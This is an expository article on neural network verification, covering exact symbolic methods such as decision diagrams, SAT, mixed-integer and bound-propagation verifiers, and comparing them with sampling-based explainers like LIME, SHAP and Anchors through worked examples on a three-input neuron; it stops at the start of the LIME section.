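# Exact symbolic verification of neural networks compared with sampling-based explainers

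## What it means to verify a network and to explain one of its decisions

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program does well on example data. Many networks are classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to one of a fixed list of classes. People write the training procedure but not the weights, so nobody can tell just by looking at a trained network what it will do with a new input, or why it put a particular loan application in the "refuse" class.

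In neural network verification, researchers try to prove that a network behaves in a stated way on every input in a stated set. Exact symbolic methods do this by rewriting the network as a logical formula or as a decision diagram, a graph that represents the same function. In explainable AI, researchers try to establish which parts of an input led to a decision. The best-known tools for this, LIME, SHAP and Anchors, are sampling-based explainers, which run the network on a limited number of inputs and estimate from the outputs which features mattered. Exact methods can also produce explanations, so the two families can be compared.

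Exact symbolic verification and sampling-based explainers both start from a classifier, which *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) treats as a function from instances to a finite number of classes, however it is computed. An instance assigns a value to every feature, or input variable, and the set of all possible instances is the input space. Three yes-or-no medical tests give eight possible instances, while a classifier that takes age and body mass index as numbers has infinitely many. A neural network usually turns a list of real numbers into one score per class, and its decision is the class with the highest score (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*).

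### A neuron with three inputs

Networks consist of neurons, which each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass the result through a fixed function. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a neuron small enough to check by hand. It takes three inputs, A, B and C, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52, and 0 otherwise.

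| A | B | C | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

The pattern is easier to see with "not-C", which is 1 when C is 0. Replacing C by 1 minus not-C turns the condition into 1.15A + 0.95B + 1.05(not-C) ≥ 1.57. One term alone is not enough, since the largest is 1.15, but any two are, since the smallest pair adds up to 2.00. So the neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of A, B and not-C hold.

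The three conditions are interchangeable in the neuron's input-output behaviour, although the weights would suggest that A counts most and B least. Someone with full access to the numbers could therefore still describe this neuron wrongly, and the risk is much greater in a network with thousands of neurons.

### Binarized and ordinary networks

In an ordinary network, the inputs, the weights and the values passed between neurons are all real numbers. The three-input neuron is a special case because its inputs and output take only two values. It therefore computes a Boolean function, which maps a string of 0s and 1s to 0 or 1. A network of such neurons is a binarized neural network (BNN).

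Researchers use that name, and the similar name "binary neural network", for somewhat different things. Shi and colleagues binarize the inputs and the neuron outputs but keep real-valued weights, like the 1.15 above. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, use a strict form in which every weight is also +1 or −1 and the constant added to the sum is a whole number. The example neuron can be written in the strict form as A + B − C ≥ 1, with the same truth table, but many neurons can't. For example, a neuron that copies A and ignores B and C can't take the strict form on those three inputs, because weights of +1 and −1 give every input equal influence.

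Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016) developed BNNs in *Binarized Neural Networks* to use less memory and replace most arithmetic with fast operations on single bits, not to make verification easier. They restricted weights and neuron outputs to +1 or −1 but allowed 8-bit pixel values into the first layer, so their image classifiers are functions of bits only if we count each pixel value as eight inputs. The loss of accuracy was modest. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, their two binarized networks misclassified 10.15% and 11.40% of test images, against 7.62% to 11.68% for the ordinary networks in their comparison.

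Boolean functions are attractive for verification because they have finitely many inputs and translate directly into logic. One can then count the inputs that have a property, as well as check whether any does. This is called model counting, where a "model" is an assignment of values that satisfies a formula. The example neuron's formula has four models, one for each row with output 1. Yang and colleagues consider such counting infeasible with verification methods aimed at more general networks.

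### Claims about every input in a set

A verification query is the question of whether a network's output has property P for every input in a given set, whereas a test checks only one input. In practice, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), verifiers search for a counterexample, which is an input in the set that violates P. Finding one disproves the property, and establishing that none exists proves it.

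Researchers most often study local robustness, which means that every input within a given distance of a chosen input gets the same class. For real-valued inputs, the distance might be the largest change to any pixel. For Boolean inputs, it is usually the number of flipped bits. At A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, all three of the neuron's conditions hold and it outputs 1. Any single flip leaves two conditions true and the output at 1, so the decision is robust to a single flip. At A = 1, B = 1, C = 1, only two conditions hold. The output is still 1, but flipping A alone changes it to 0, so this decision is not robust to a single flip.

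Robustness around one input is a local claim, whereas a global claim covers the whole input space. For the neuron, one true global claim is that switching A from 0 to 1 never turns an output of 1 into 0. Fairness requirements often have this form, for example that two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute always get the same decision. One weakness of global claims, which *VeriFlow* (2024) addresses, is that the whole input space includes noise and regions without training data. There are 2^256 black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, and nearly all of them look like static. A counterexample among these disproves the global claim but may be of no practical interest. *VeriFlow* therefore restricts the query to inputs that a second, generative model rates as typical of the data.

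How far one can rely on a verifier depends on whether it is sound and complete. It is sound if everything it reports as proved is true of the network it was given, and complete if, with enough time, it settles every query. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Szász and colleagues use a slightly weaker definition of completeness, under which a verifier need only return "true" whenever the property holds. By that definition, a program that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" when it finds none is complete but not sound. Many practical verifiers give up completeness for speed. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), for instance, encloses the network's output between linear upper and lower bounds. If the property holds for everything between the bounds, it holds for the network, but if it fails for something between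 them, the network may still satisfy it because the bounds may be too loose.

The phrase "the network it was given" matters in that definition because a proof about that network may not hold for the program that runs. Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers analyse a network as a function on exact real numbers, whereas the deployed program rounds. In single precision, a common computer format for numbers, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 0 instead of 1.

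### Claims about which features mattered

The claim "No input in this set changes the output" is either true or false. Researchers have defined "mattered" in several ways, so the claim "These features mattered for this decision" is true or false only once someone specifies a definition.

One way to define an explanation is by sufficiency. An abductive explanation, also called a prime-implicant explanation, is a set of feature values that fixes the network's output whatever the other features are, and it is minimal in that dropping any feature breaks the guarantee. For the neuron at A = 1, B = 1, C = 1, the only such explanation is A = 1 and B = 1. At A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 there are three, since any two of the values are sufficient. Darwiche separates this question from that of which minimal changes would alter the decision. Changing A or B alone is enough at the first input, while the second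 requires changing two features.

The answer also depends on which inputs are considered. Boumazouza and colleagues require the guarantee only within a stated neighbourhood of the input. If the neighbourhood of A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 contains only single flips, the abductive explanation is empty, because no single flip changes the output and so no feature needs fixing. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, instead consider global sufficient reasons, which are sets of features whose values determine the output for every input in the space. The neuron's only global sufficient reason is all three features. Bassan and colleagues note that strict global reasons often include nearly every feature and so explain little.

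Another definition of explanation is attribution, which gives every feature a number for its share of the influence on a prediction. For the input A = 1, B = 1, C = 1, the abductive explanation leaves out C because A and B guarantee the prediction without it. Yet C = 1 lowered the weighted sum by 1.05, so an attribution method could reasonably give C a negative number.

A probabilistic version of sufficiency falls between the strict guarantee and the score. It requires an input distribution, which states how likely each input is. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain a decision by a rule such as "A = 1" and measure the rule by its precision. This is the probability that an input matching the rule gets the same output as the explained input. If all eight inputs are equally likely, the rule "A = 1" has precision 3/4 for an output of 1, since three of its four rows give that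 output. If C is instead 1 with probability 0.9 and B is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, the precision drops to 0.55, although the neuron has not changed. Abductive explanations such as "A = 1 and B = 1" need no input distribution, because they have precision 1 under any distribution that can produce a matching input.

### Access to the weights, or only to the answers

Exact symbolic methods need the weights because they translate the network itself. Anchors only needs to query the network, submitting inputs and observing outputs, so it also works on a commercial service whose owner keeps the weights secret. However, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) note in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that gradient-based explainers often rely on the model's parameters.

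Queries alone can prove a property of a network if there are few enough possible inputs to test them all. The example neuron has only eight, so eight queries fully determine its behavior. Testing all 2^256 images is infeasible, and the images left out of a sample could change the conclusion. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, make this difference precise by stating the same definition of sufficiency over all inputs and then over a given sample. Suppose the sample for the neuron contains every input except A = 1, B = 0, C = 1. "A = 1" is then sufficient for an output of 1 over the sample, but not over all inputs, because the missing input has A = 1 and does not produce an output of 1.

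### Two meanings of coverage

The word "coverage" is ambiguous in this literature. Verification researchers usually mean the set of possible inputs about which a result establishes something, which can be called input coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues mean the probability that a rule applies to an input drawn from the distribution. This probability is better called rule coverage, and it changes with the distribution.

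The rule "A = 1 and B = 1" shows the difference between input coverage and rule coverage. A proof that the rule guarantees an output of 1 has an input coverage of two inputs, the last two rows of the table, whatever the input distribution. The rule coverage is 1/4 if all inputs are equally likely, and 0.81 if A and B are independent and each is 1 with probability 0.9. High rule coverage does not imply a strong guarantee. The rule "A = 1" has higher rule coverage in both cases (1/2 and 0.9), but with a precision of 3/4, it does not guarantee the output for any matching input that has not been run through the network.

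LIME explains a decision by a weighted list of features, but doesn't show which other inputs the list applies to. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the word "not" counts towards a positive verdict in one film review, and a reader who assumes the same of the next review gets it wrong. They had good reason to care about the coverage of rules, since a rule at least shows where it applies. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg have an equivalent notion, the local mass of an explanation, which is the probability of the region where it applies. Yang and colleagues use "coverage" differently, to mean the share of verification queries for which their software produced a fully certified answer.

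### Finding a question that both can answer

Exact verification and sampling-based explainers often address different questions, so both can be right and still disagree. Létoffé and colleagues give a small example, a model with two binary features. The model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, it outputs 3/2 if the second is 1 and −1/2 if the second is 0. The prediction to explain is the output of 1 when both features are 1.

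Fixing the first feature determines the output, so that feature alone is the abductive explanation and the second is irrelevant. SHAP estimates how much fixing a feature changes the expected output, averaged over the orders in which the features can be fixed. If all four inputs are equally likely, fixing the first feature first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, and fixing it after the second lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1. These changes cancel, so the first feature scores 0 even though fixing it determines the output, while the irrelevant second feature scores 1/4.

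These scores are exact, so more sampling would not remove the conflict. Létoffé and colleagues call them misleading, and they do mislead a reader who takes a score of 0 to mean "the output does not depend on this feature", but they are correct for a reader who wants to know the average shift in the expected output. A benchmark cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what a person wants to know when they ask "why?"

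Sufficiency is the most promising basis for comparing the two approaches. Bassan and colleagues define a sufficient reason at level δ as a set of features that, when fixed, preserves the output with probability at least δ. Setting δ to 1 gives the strict definition. *Anchors* estimates the same probability for its rules and calls it precision, which *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) treats as a robustness probability. On a small enough network, an exact method can compute a rule's true precision, giving a reference for checking an explainer's estimate. In the example, "A = 1" has precision 3/4 when all inputs are equally likely. The exact method and the explainer must use the same input distribution, though. If the samples never include C = 1, they omit the counterexample A = 1, B = 0, C = 1, and "A = 1" has precision 1 on those samples.

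Attribution scores are harder to test this way. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg leave Shapley-based methods such as SHAP out of their framework because it is unclear what region of inputs the scores describe, or what simple classifier they represent. A tester has to add a claim that SHAP does not make, such as that the top-ranked features form a sufficient set. The alternative is to compare the estimated scores with exact scores under the same definition. This is a fair test of the tool, but it measures only the estimation error and does not show whether the definition was the right one.

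## How exact symbolic methods work

Exact methods use either compilation or solver-based verification. Compilation rewrites the whole network as a decision diagram or similar structure, which can then be used to answer many different questions quickly. Solver-based verification combines the network and a single question in one formula and searches for an input that satisfies it. Compilation works only for small networks, but it can count the inputs that have a property, whereas a solver normally finds one such input or proves that none exists.

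### A neuron as a decision diagram

An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) works like a flowchart. Each node tests one variable and has one exit for the value 1 and another for the value 0. The exits taken for a given input lead to an end point that gives the output. Every path tests the variables in the same order, and identical parts are merged.

The three-input neuron from the previous section outputs 1 when at least two of A, B and not-C hold. With the variable order A, B, C, its OBDD has four nodes. For each node, the last column of the table gives the number of settings of that node's variable and the later variables that lead to an output of 1.

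| Node | If the variable is 1 | If the variable is 0 | Settings that lead to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | Go to "B after A = 1" | Go to "B after A = 0" | 4 of 8 |
| B after A = 1 | Output 1 | Go to C | 3 of 4 |
| B after A = 0 | Go to C | Output 0 | 1 of 4 |
| C | Output 0 | Output 1 | 1 of 2 |

A tree without sharing would need seven nodes, four of them for C. Two of those four disappear because C doesn't matter when A and B are equal. The other two merge into one. When A = 1 and B = 0, the neuron outputs 1 if −1.05C ≥ −0.63, and when A = 0 and B = 1, it outputs 1 if −1.05C ≥ −0.43. The thresholds differ, but both conditions hold exactly when C = 0.

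Compilers use such mergers. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018), Shih, Choi and Darwiche expand a diagram one variable at a time and merge nodes whose remaining tests are equivalent. They simplified a 2003 algorithm by Chan and Darwiche for naive Bayes classifiers. These classifiers add up evidence from each feature and compare the total with a threshold. A neuron with a yes-or-no output does the same, so Shi and colleagues could use Chan and Darwiche's algorithm for neurons.

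For n inputs, the resulting OBDD has at most on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes. Levels near the top have few nodes because the first i variables have only 2^i settings. Levels near the bottom have few because the remaining tests have the same weights and differ only in their thresholds. With m variables left, the weighted sum takes at most 2^m values, so there are at most 2^m + 1 different tests. The diagram can therefore be widest in the middle, where both limits are near 2^(n/2). For 20 inputs, the bound is about a thousand nodes, compared with a million rows in the truth table. For 256 inputs, it is about 3.4 × 10^38, and a diagram anywhere near that size would be impossible to build. Many diagrams are far smaller, but the problem is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm is fast on every neuron.

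Whole-number weights make mergers more common, because many settings then leave the same threshold. Shi and colleagues give a bound of order nW nodes for this case, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. They build a table with a row for each variable and a column for each threshold that could remain, and each cell is a node. Setting a variable to 0 leads straight down to the next row, and setting it to 1 also moves sideways by the variable's weight. For the example neuron in the form A + B − C ≥ 1, W is 4 and nW is 12, while the actual diagram has four nodes.

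This bound applies to real weights once they are rounded to integers. Multiplying the example neuron's weights and threshold by ten and dropping the decimals gives 11A + 9B − 10C ≥ 5, which has the same truth table as the original and a W of 35. Keeping one more digit makes W about ten times larger. In other neurons, dropping digits may change some outputs, and then a proof about the rounded network may not hold for the original.

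### Neurons that only count

In a strict BNN, every weight is +1 or −1, and a neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least k of its n literals (each an input or its negation) are true. This condition is called a cardinality constraint. The example neuron has the literals A, B and not-C, with k = 2.

Trained BNNs usually also contain batch normalization, which shifts and rescales each weighted sum by real numbers. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan et al., 2017) shows how to absorb this step into the neuron's threshold. In one example, the inputs x1 and x2 are each +1 or −1, the weights are +1 and −1, and the neuron has five other real-valued parameters. Solving for the threshold shows that the output is +1 exactly when x1 − x2 is at least about −1.27. Since x1 − x2 is always a whole number, the threshold can be rounded up to −1 without changing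 the output. The condition fails only when x1 = −1 and x2 = +1, so the neuron reduces to the logical condition "x1 or not-x2".

*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) turns a cardinality constraint directly into an OBDD. The nodes form a grid, where the row gives the number of literals that have held so far and the column gives the number that have failed. Each literal that holds leads one row down, and each that fails leads one column across. The output is 1 once k literals have held, and 0 once n − k + 1 have failed, because k literals can then no longer hold. The grid has k(n − k + 1) nodes, which is of order (n − k)k. For the example neuron this gives 2 × 2 = 4 nodes, the same four as in the table.

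A neuron with 784 inputs, enough for a 28-by-28 black-and-white image, needs at most 392 × 393 = 154,056 nodes, compared with a general bound of order 2^392 for that many inputs.

### From neurons to a network

A network's diagram can be large even when the diagrams for its neurons are small. Shi and colleagues first turn each neuron's diagram into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, then connect these circuits in the same way as the neurons. The combined circuit computes exactly the network's function, but it may be no easier to analyse than the network. Even checking whether any input gives an output of 1 can require a long search.

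They therefore compile the circuit again, into a sentential decision diagram (SDD). SDDs are easy to query because the parts that feed an AND gate share no variables, and no two parts that feed an OR gate can be 1 at the same time. This lets a program count satisfying inputs by multiplying at AND gates and adding at OR gates. The example neuron computes "(not-C and (A or B)) or (C and A and B)". The two halves can't both hold, because they need different values of C. Three settings of A and B satisfy the first half and one satisfies the second, so there are four satisfying inputs in total.

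An OBDD branches on the value of one variable at a time. An SDD can branch on conditions about a group of variables, such as "A and B are equal" and "A and B differ", as long as exactly one condition at each branch holds. For some functions, this makes the SDD exponentially smaller than the OBDD. OBDDs are a special case of SDDs, so using an SDD need not increase the size much.

Shi and colleagues build the SDD from the inputs upwards, combining diagrams at each gate. Negating an SDD takes time proportional to its size, and joining two SDDs of sizes s and t with AND or OR takes time of order s × t. Each operation is fast on its own, but its output is the input to the next, so a long series can still take exponential time.

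Zhang and colleagues keep to OBDDs and limit their growth by restricting the inputs. For example, a user might ask only about inputs within two bit flips of (1, 1, 1, 0, 0). This region is itself a cardinality constraint, since at least three of x1, x2, x3, not-x4 and not-x5 must hold. The program starts from the region's diagram and adds the network layer by layer, considering only the bit patterns that earlier layers can produce from inputs in the region. It ends with one diagram per class, representing the inputs in the region that the network assigns to that class. Answers computed from these diagrams are exact, but they cover only the region, which may be a tiny part of the input space.

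### The order of the variables

The order of the variables doesn't affect the size of the example neuron's diagram, because its three conditions are interchangeable, but it can greatly affect the size of a network's diagram. For example, suppose a two-layer network takes pairs of inputs, x1 and y1, x2 and y2, and so on, and outputs 1 if both members of at least one pair are 1. With 20 pairs, the diagram needs 40 nodes if each pair's variables are next to each other in the order. If all the x variables come first, it needs 2,097,150 nodes, because it must have a separate path for every combination of their values.

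Finding the best variable order is itself NP-hard. Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023), in *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, point out that n variables have n! possible orders, or about 2.4 × 10^18 for 20 variables. Their method needs no order in advance and builds a neuron's diagram layer by layer, choosing each variable for how well it helps to separate inputs with different outputs. The diagram's size then depends on the neuron's margin, which is how far the weighted sum is from the threshold at the closest input. But the method runs through all 2^n inputs of the neuron, which is easy for a 3-by-3 image filter with nine inputs and impossible for a neuron with hundreds.

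### Questions a finished diagram answers quickly

Counting takes a single pass through an OBDD from bottom to top, as shown in the last column of the neuron's table. The same pass gives the exact precision of a rule. For example, the node "B after A = 1" leads to an output of 1 for three of its four settings, so the rule "A = 1" has a precision of 3/4 when all inputs are equally likely.

A pass through the diagram also finds the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different output. For each node, the program computes the fewest flips needed to reach the opposite output, given the input's values for the remaining variables. It compares keeping the variable's value, which adds no flips, with changing it, which adds one.

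For the input A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, reaching an output of 0 from node C takes one flip. From "B after A = 1", it takes two, because keeping B = 1 guarantees an output of 1, so both B and C must be flipped. From "B after A = 0", it takes one. The program can therefore keep A and make two flips below it, or flip A and make one more. Both routes take two flips, so this input's robustness is two.

Shi and colleagues also compute the average robustness over all inputs without going through them one by one. They start from the set of inputs with output 1 and keep only those that stay in the set after any single flip. Repeating this step gives the inputs whose output stays 1 after any two flips, then any three, and so on. For the example neuron, the first set has four inputs, the second contains only A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, and the third is empty. Three inputs therefore have robustness 1 and one has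 robustness 2. The inputs with output 0 split in the same way, so the average is (3 + 2 + 3 + 2)/8 = 1.25 flips.

This average gives equal weight to every possible input, including images that look like static. Tang and colleagues consider it of little practical use and instead average the exact robustness of the inputs in a sample. Their average doesn't cover the whole input space, but if the sampled inputs are realistic, it is closer to what a user is likely to care about.

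Irrelevant inputs are even easier to find, because the output of a fully reduced OBDD depends on a variable only if some node tests it. Shi and colleagues found pixels in the interior of an image that had no effect on their network's output, although the network's structure connected them to it. With a fixed variable order, each function has only one reduced OBDD, so two networks are equivalent exactly when their diagrams are identical.

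Some inputs can push the output in only one direction. In the example neuron, raising A or B never changes an output of 1 to 0, and raising C never changes an output of 0 to 1. According to Shih and colleagues, checking whether every input of a function can only push its output up takes time quadratic in the size of the function's OBDD.

### Abductive explanations from a diagram

For the input A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, the abductive explanations are {A, B}, {A, not-C} and {B, not-C}. Shih and colleagues compute such sets by deciding at each node whether to leave out its variable or keep it. If A is left out, the remaining values must guarantee an output of 1 whether A is 1 or 0. The stricter case is A = 0, which needs both B and not-C, so {B, not-C} is an explanation. If A = 1 is kept, either B or not-C is enough, which gives {A, B} and {A, not-C}. The method also discards any set containing A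 that would work without it, because that set is not minimal.

Minimal sets can differ in size. In another example from Shih and colleagues, a classifier admits a student who has work experience and good grades, passed the entrance exam and is applying for the first time. Work experience and good grades are enough to guarantee admission. Passing the exam and being a first-time applicant are also enough when combined with either work experience or good grades. All three explanations are minimal, although one has two features and the others have three. A single decision can have many more explanations. Shih and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the party of members of the US Congress from 16 votes, and found 30 abductive explanations for its decision on one Republican.

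Listing every explanation may be impractical, but one formula, which Darwiche calls the complete reason for a decision, can cover them all. For A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, the complete reason is "at least two of A, B and not-C", and the three explanations are its shortest sufficient parts. A program can compute the complete reason from an OBDD in linear time.

Abductive explanations can be too specific when features are numeric. Darwiche describes a decision tree that returns yes for a 42-year-old with a body mass index of 28. The tree divides both quantities into ranges, and the complete reason repeats the two ranges that contain this person's values. Darwiche's general reason is a weaker condition that also guarantees a yes. It requires the person to be at least 18 with an index of at least 27, or at least 40 with an index of at least 25. The person can learn much more from it about how far their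 age and index could change without changing the decision.

### One question at a time with a SAT solver

A SAT solver takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Narodytska and colleagues translate a whole BNN into such a formula, so they don't need a diagram of the network. For each neuron, they introduce variables that keep a running count of its true literals. The variable r(i, j) is true exactly when at least j of the first i literals hold. This happens if j of the first i − 1 hold, or if j − 1 of them do and the ith also holds. The neuron's output is the last of these variables. For the example neuron, it is r(3, 2), which is "(A and B) or (not-C and (A or B))".

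To check whether the decision at A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 is robust to a single flip, the user adds to the formula the conditions that the input differs from this one in at most one place and that the output is 0. No values satisfy the whole formula, so the solver reports that it is unsatisfiable, which proves that the decision is robust. If the user allows two flips, the solver finds a counterexample, such as A = 0, B = 0, C = 0. Narodytska and colleagues also compare two whole networks this way, by giving them the same input and requiring different outputs.

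A solver can avoid trying every input. It guesses a value and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it records a rule that excludes every other guess that would fail for the same reason. If the example neuron must output 1 and the solver has guessed A = 0, it can immediately infer that B = 1 and C = 0.

According to Yang and colleagues, a formula of this kind for a network with a few hundred neurons can have millions of variables and clauses, the short OR-conditions that make up SAT formulas. Their solver therefore keeps each neuron as a single constraint and applies rules like the one above directly.

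Narodytska and colleagues shorten the search differently, by dividing the network in two. One solver call finds a first-layer output that some allowed input can produce, and another checks whether the later layers can turn it into a wrong answer. If they can't, the solver works out which bits of that output ruled out a wrong answer and excludes all first-layer outputs that share them.

### Networks with real-valued inputs

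Ordinary networks have infinitely many possible inputs, so verifiers need arithmetic as well as logic. Most of these networks use the ReLU function, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Once a verifier has fixed whether each neuron's sum is positive or negative, the network is linear and easy to analyse. This is difficult for large networks because N undecided neurons have up to 2^N combinations of signs.

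Mixed-integer programming represents each choice with a variable d that is 0 or 1. *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (Lazarus and Kochenderfer, 2022) encodes a ReLU neuron with weighted sum s and output z in four conditions: z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ ud and z ≤ s − l(1 − d), where l and u are known lower and upper limits on s. The conditions force z to equal s if d is 1, and 0 if d is 0. The solver then looks for an allowed input whose output violates the property. A similar encoding covers neurons that output only +1 or −1, so the approach also works for partly binarized networks.

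Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends SAT solving with arithmetic. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes Reluplex, an early tool that adapts the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, to ReLU neurons. Reluplex splits a neuron into its two cases only when the search requires it.

Many current verifiers use bound propagation, which places simple lower and upper limits on each neuron's output and carries them through the network. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, two neurons compute p = ReLU(x) and r = ReLU(2x − 1), and the output is p − r. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5, and the task is to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6. The simplest limits, p ≤ 1 and r ≥ 0, show only that the output is at most 1, which is too loose to prove this.

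Limits that depend on x are tighter. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the usual choice, which places each undecided ReLU neuron between two straight lines. In the example, p is at most (x + 1)/2, and r is at least a(2x − 1) for any a from 0 to 1. The verifier can choose a, and 0.25 is best because x then cancels out. The new limit on the output is 0.75, which is still not enough to prove the claim.

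Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the problem into cases. If x is negative, both neurons output 0, so the network does too. If x is 0 or more, p is exactly x, and choosing a = 0.5 limits the output to x − 0.5(2x − 1) = 0.5. The claim therefore holds for every x. In general, the verifier keeps splitting until it has proved the property in every part or found a counterexample. Once it has fixed every ReLU neuron as active or inactive, only linear constraints remain. These can be analysed exactly, and the method is complete if the verifier does so. However, the number of parts can grow exponentially, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes.

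In the example, splitting on p divides the range of x. Deeper in a network, a condition such as "this neuron's sum is positive" describes a complicated set of inputs, and basic bound propagation can't make full use of it. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) adds each such condition to the bound with an adjustable penalty, then tunes the penalties to make the bound as tight as possible. The method runs efficiently on graphics processors and avoids a slow linear-programming step for every part. The verifier α,β-CROWN builds on this method and, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), now also uses cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the bounds.

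### Explanations from repeated solver calls

Any complete solver can also produce abductive explanations. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) start with all of an input's feature values fixed. They then free one feature at a time and use the solver to check whether any input that matches the remaining fixed values gets a different output. If one does, they fix the feature again; otherwise, it stays free.

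At A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, the program might try freeing A first. With B = 1 and C = 0 fixed, the output is 1 whatever A is, so A stays free. Freeing B as well would allow A = 0, B = 0, C = 0, and freeing C instead would allow A = 0, B = 1, C = 1. Both give 0, so B and C stay fixed and the result is {B, not-C}. Starting with B gives {A, not-C}, and starting with C gives {A, B}.

One pass over the features is enough to find a minimal set. If freeing a feature was unsafe earlier, it is still unsafe after the program has freed others, because the earlier counterexample still applies. The program therefore calls the solver once per feature, which means three calls for the example neuron and 784 for a 28-by-28 image.

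Finding the smallest explanation is much harder than finding a minimal one. Each counterexample from the solver differs from the original input in certain features, and any valid explanation must fix at least one of them. Ignatiev and colleagues repeatedly choose the smallest set of features that meets this requirement for every counterexample found so far, and test it with the solver. In the worst case, this takes exponentially many solver calls. On a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, minimal explanations averaged 11.4 features and took 0.06 seconds each with a mixed-integer solver. The smallest explanations averaged 9.4 features, only two fewer, and took 2.89 seconds each, nearly 50 times as long.

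Images were harder, although the networks had only one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons. A minimal explanation took about 53 seconds on average and fixed 64% of the pixels, and no search for a smallest one finished within an hour. The explanation also depended on the order in which the program freed pixels. When it started at the top left, the explanation ended up in the lower part of the image. When it started far from the centre, the result looked more sensible. Both explanations carry the same guarantee, so the pixels left out of an explanation are not necessarily unimportant.

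Ignatiev and colleagues also explained the congressional voting record that Shih and colleagues had needed at least nine votes to explain. They trained four neural networks on the same data and found explanations of three to five votes. They suggest that neural networks may generalize better, but the shorter explanations are weak evidence for that, because they may just mean that the networks depend little on the other votes. The comparison also doesn't show that either method of explanation is better, since the classifiers are different.

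### Counting without a diagram

When a network is too large to compile, a program can still estimate how many inputs have a property. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) does this for BNNs with a tool, NPAQ, that turns the network and the property into a logical formula and passes it to an approximate model counter. The formula must have exactly one solution for each input with the property. If its other variables could take more than one set of values for the same input, the counter would count that input more than once. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) lists robustness, fairness and the effectiveness of trojan attacks, which plant hidden triggers in a network, among the properties NPAQ can measure.

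Approximate counters such as ApproxMC add random parity conditions to the formula, for example that an even number of certain variables must be 1. Each condition removes about half of the solutions. If 61 solutions remain after 14 conditions, a solver can list them all, and multiplying 61 by 2^14 gives an estimate of 999,424 solutions for the original formula. Any one estimate may be far off by chance, so the program repeats the process with new random conditions and takes the median.

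The estimate is guaranteed to be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses ε and δ. If ε is 0.8, δ is 0.2 and the true count is 1,000, the estimate lies between 556 and 1,800 at least 80% of the time. The probability comes from the counter's random choices, so the guarantee does not depend on which inputs someone tested. Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee, but Zhang and colleagues note that high precision and confidence usually require a prohibitive amount of computation.

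Because the error is relative to the true count, the guarantee holds even for very rare failures. Suppose a BNN has 100 input bits and gives the wrong output on 2^60 of its 2^100 inputs, or about one in a trillion. A million random test inputs would almost certainly include none of these failures. An approximate counter that finishes would estimate their number to within the chosen factor, with the stated probability.

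## How sampling-based explainers work and what their statistics guarantee

LIME, SHAP and Anchors only run the network on altered copies of the input, whereas an approximate counter works on a formula built from the network's weights. The three explainers differ in how they make the copies and in what they compute from the outputs.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). A network too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave almost like a linear formula near one input. LIME fits such a formula and presents its coefficients as the explanation.

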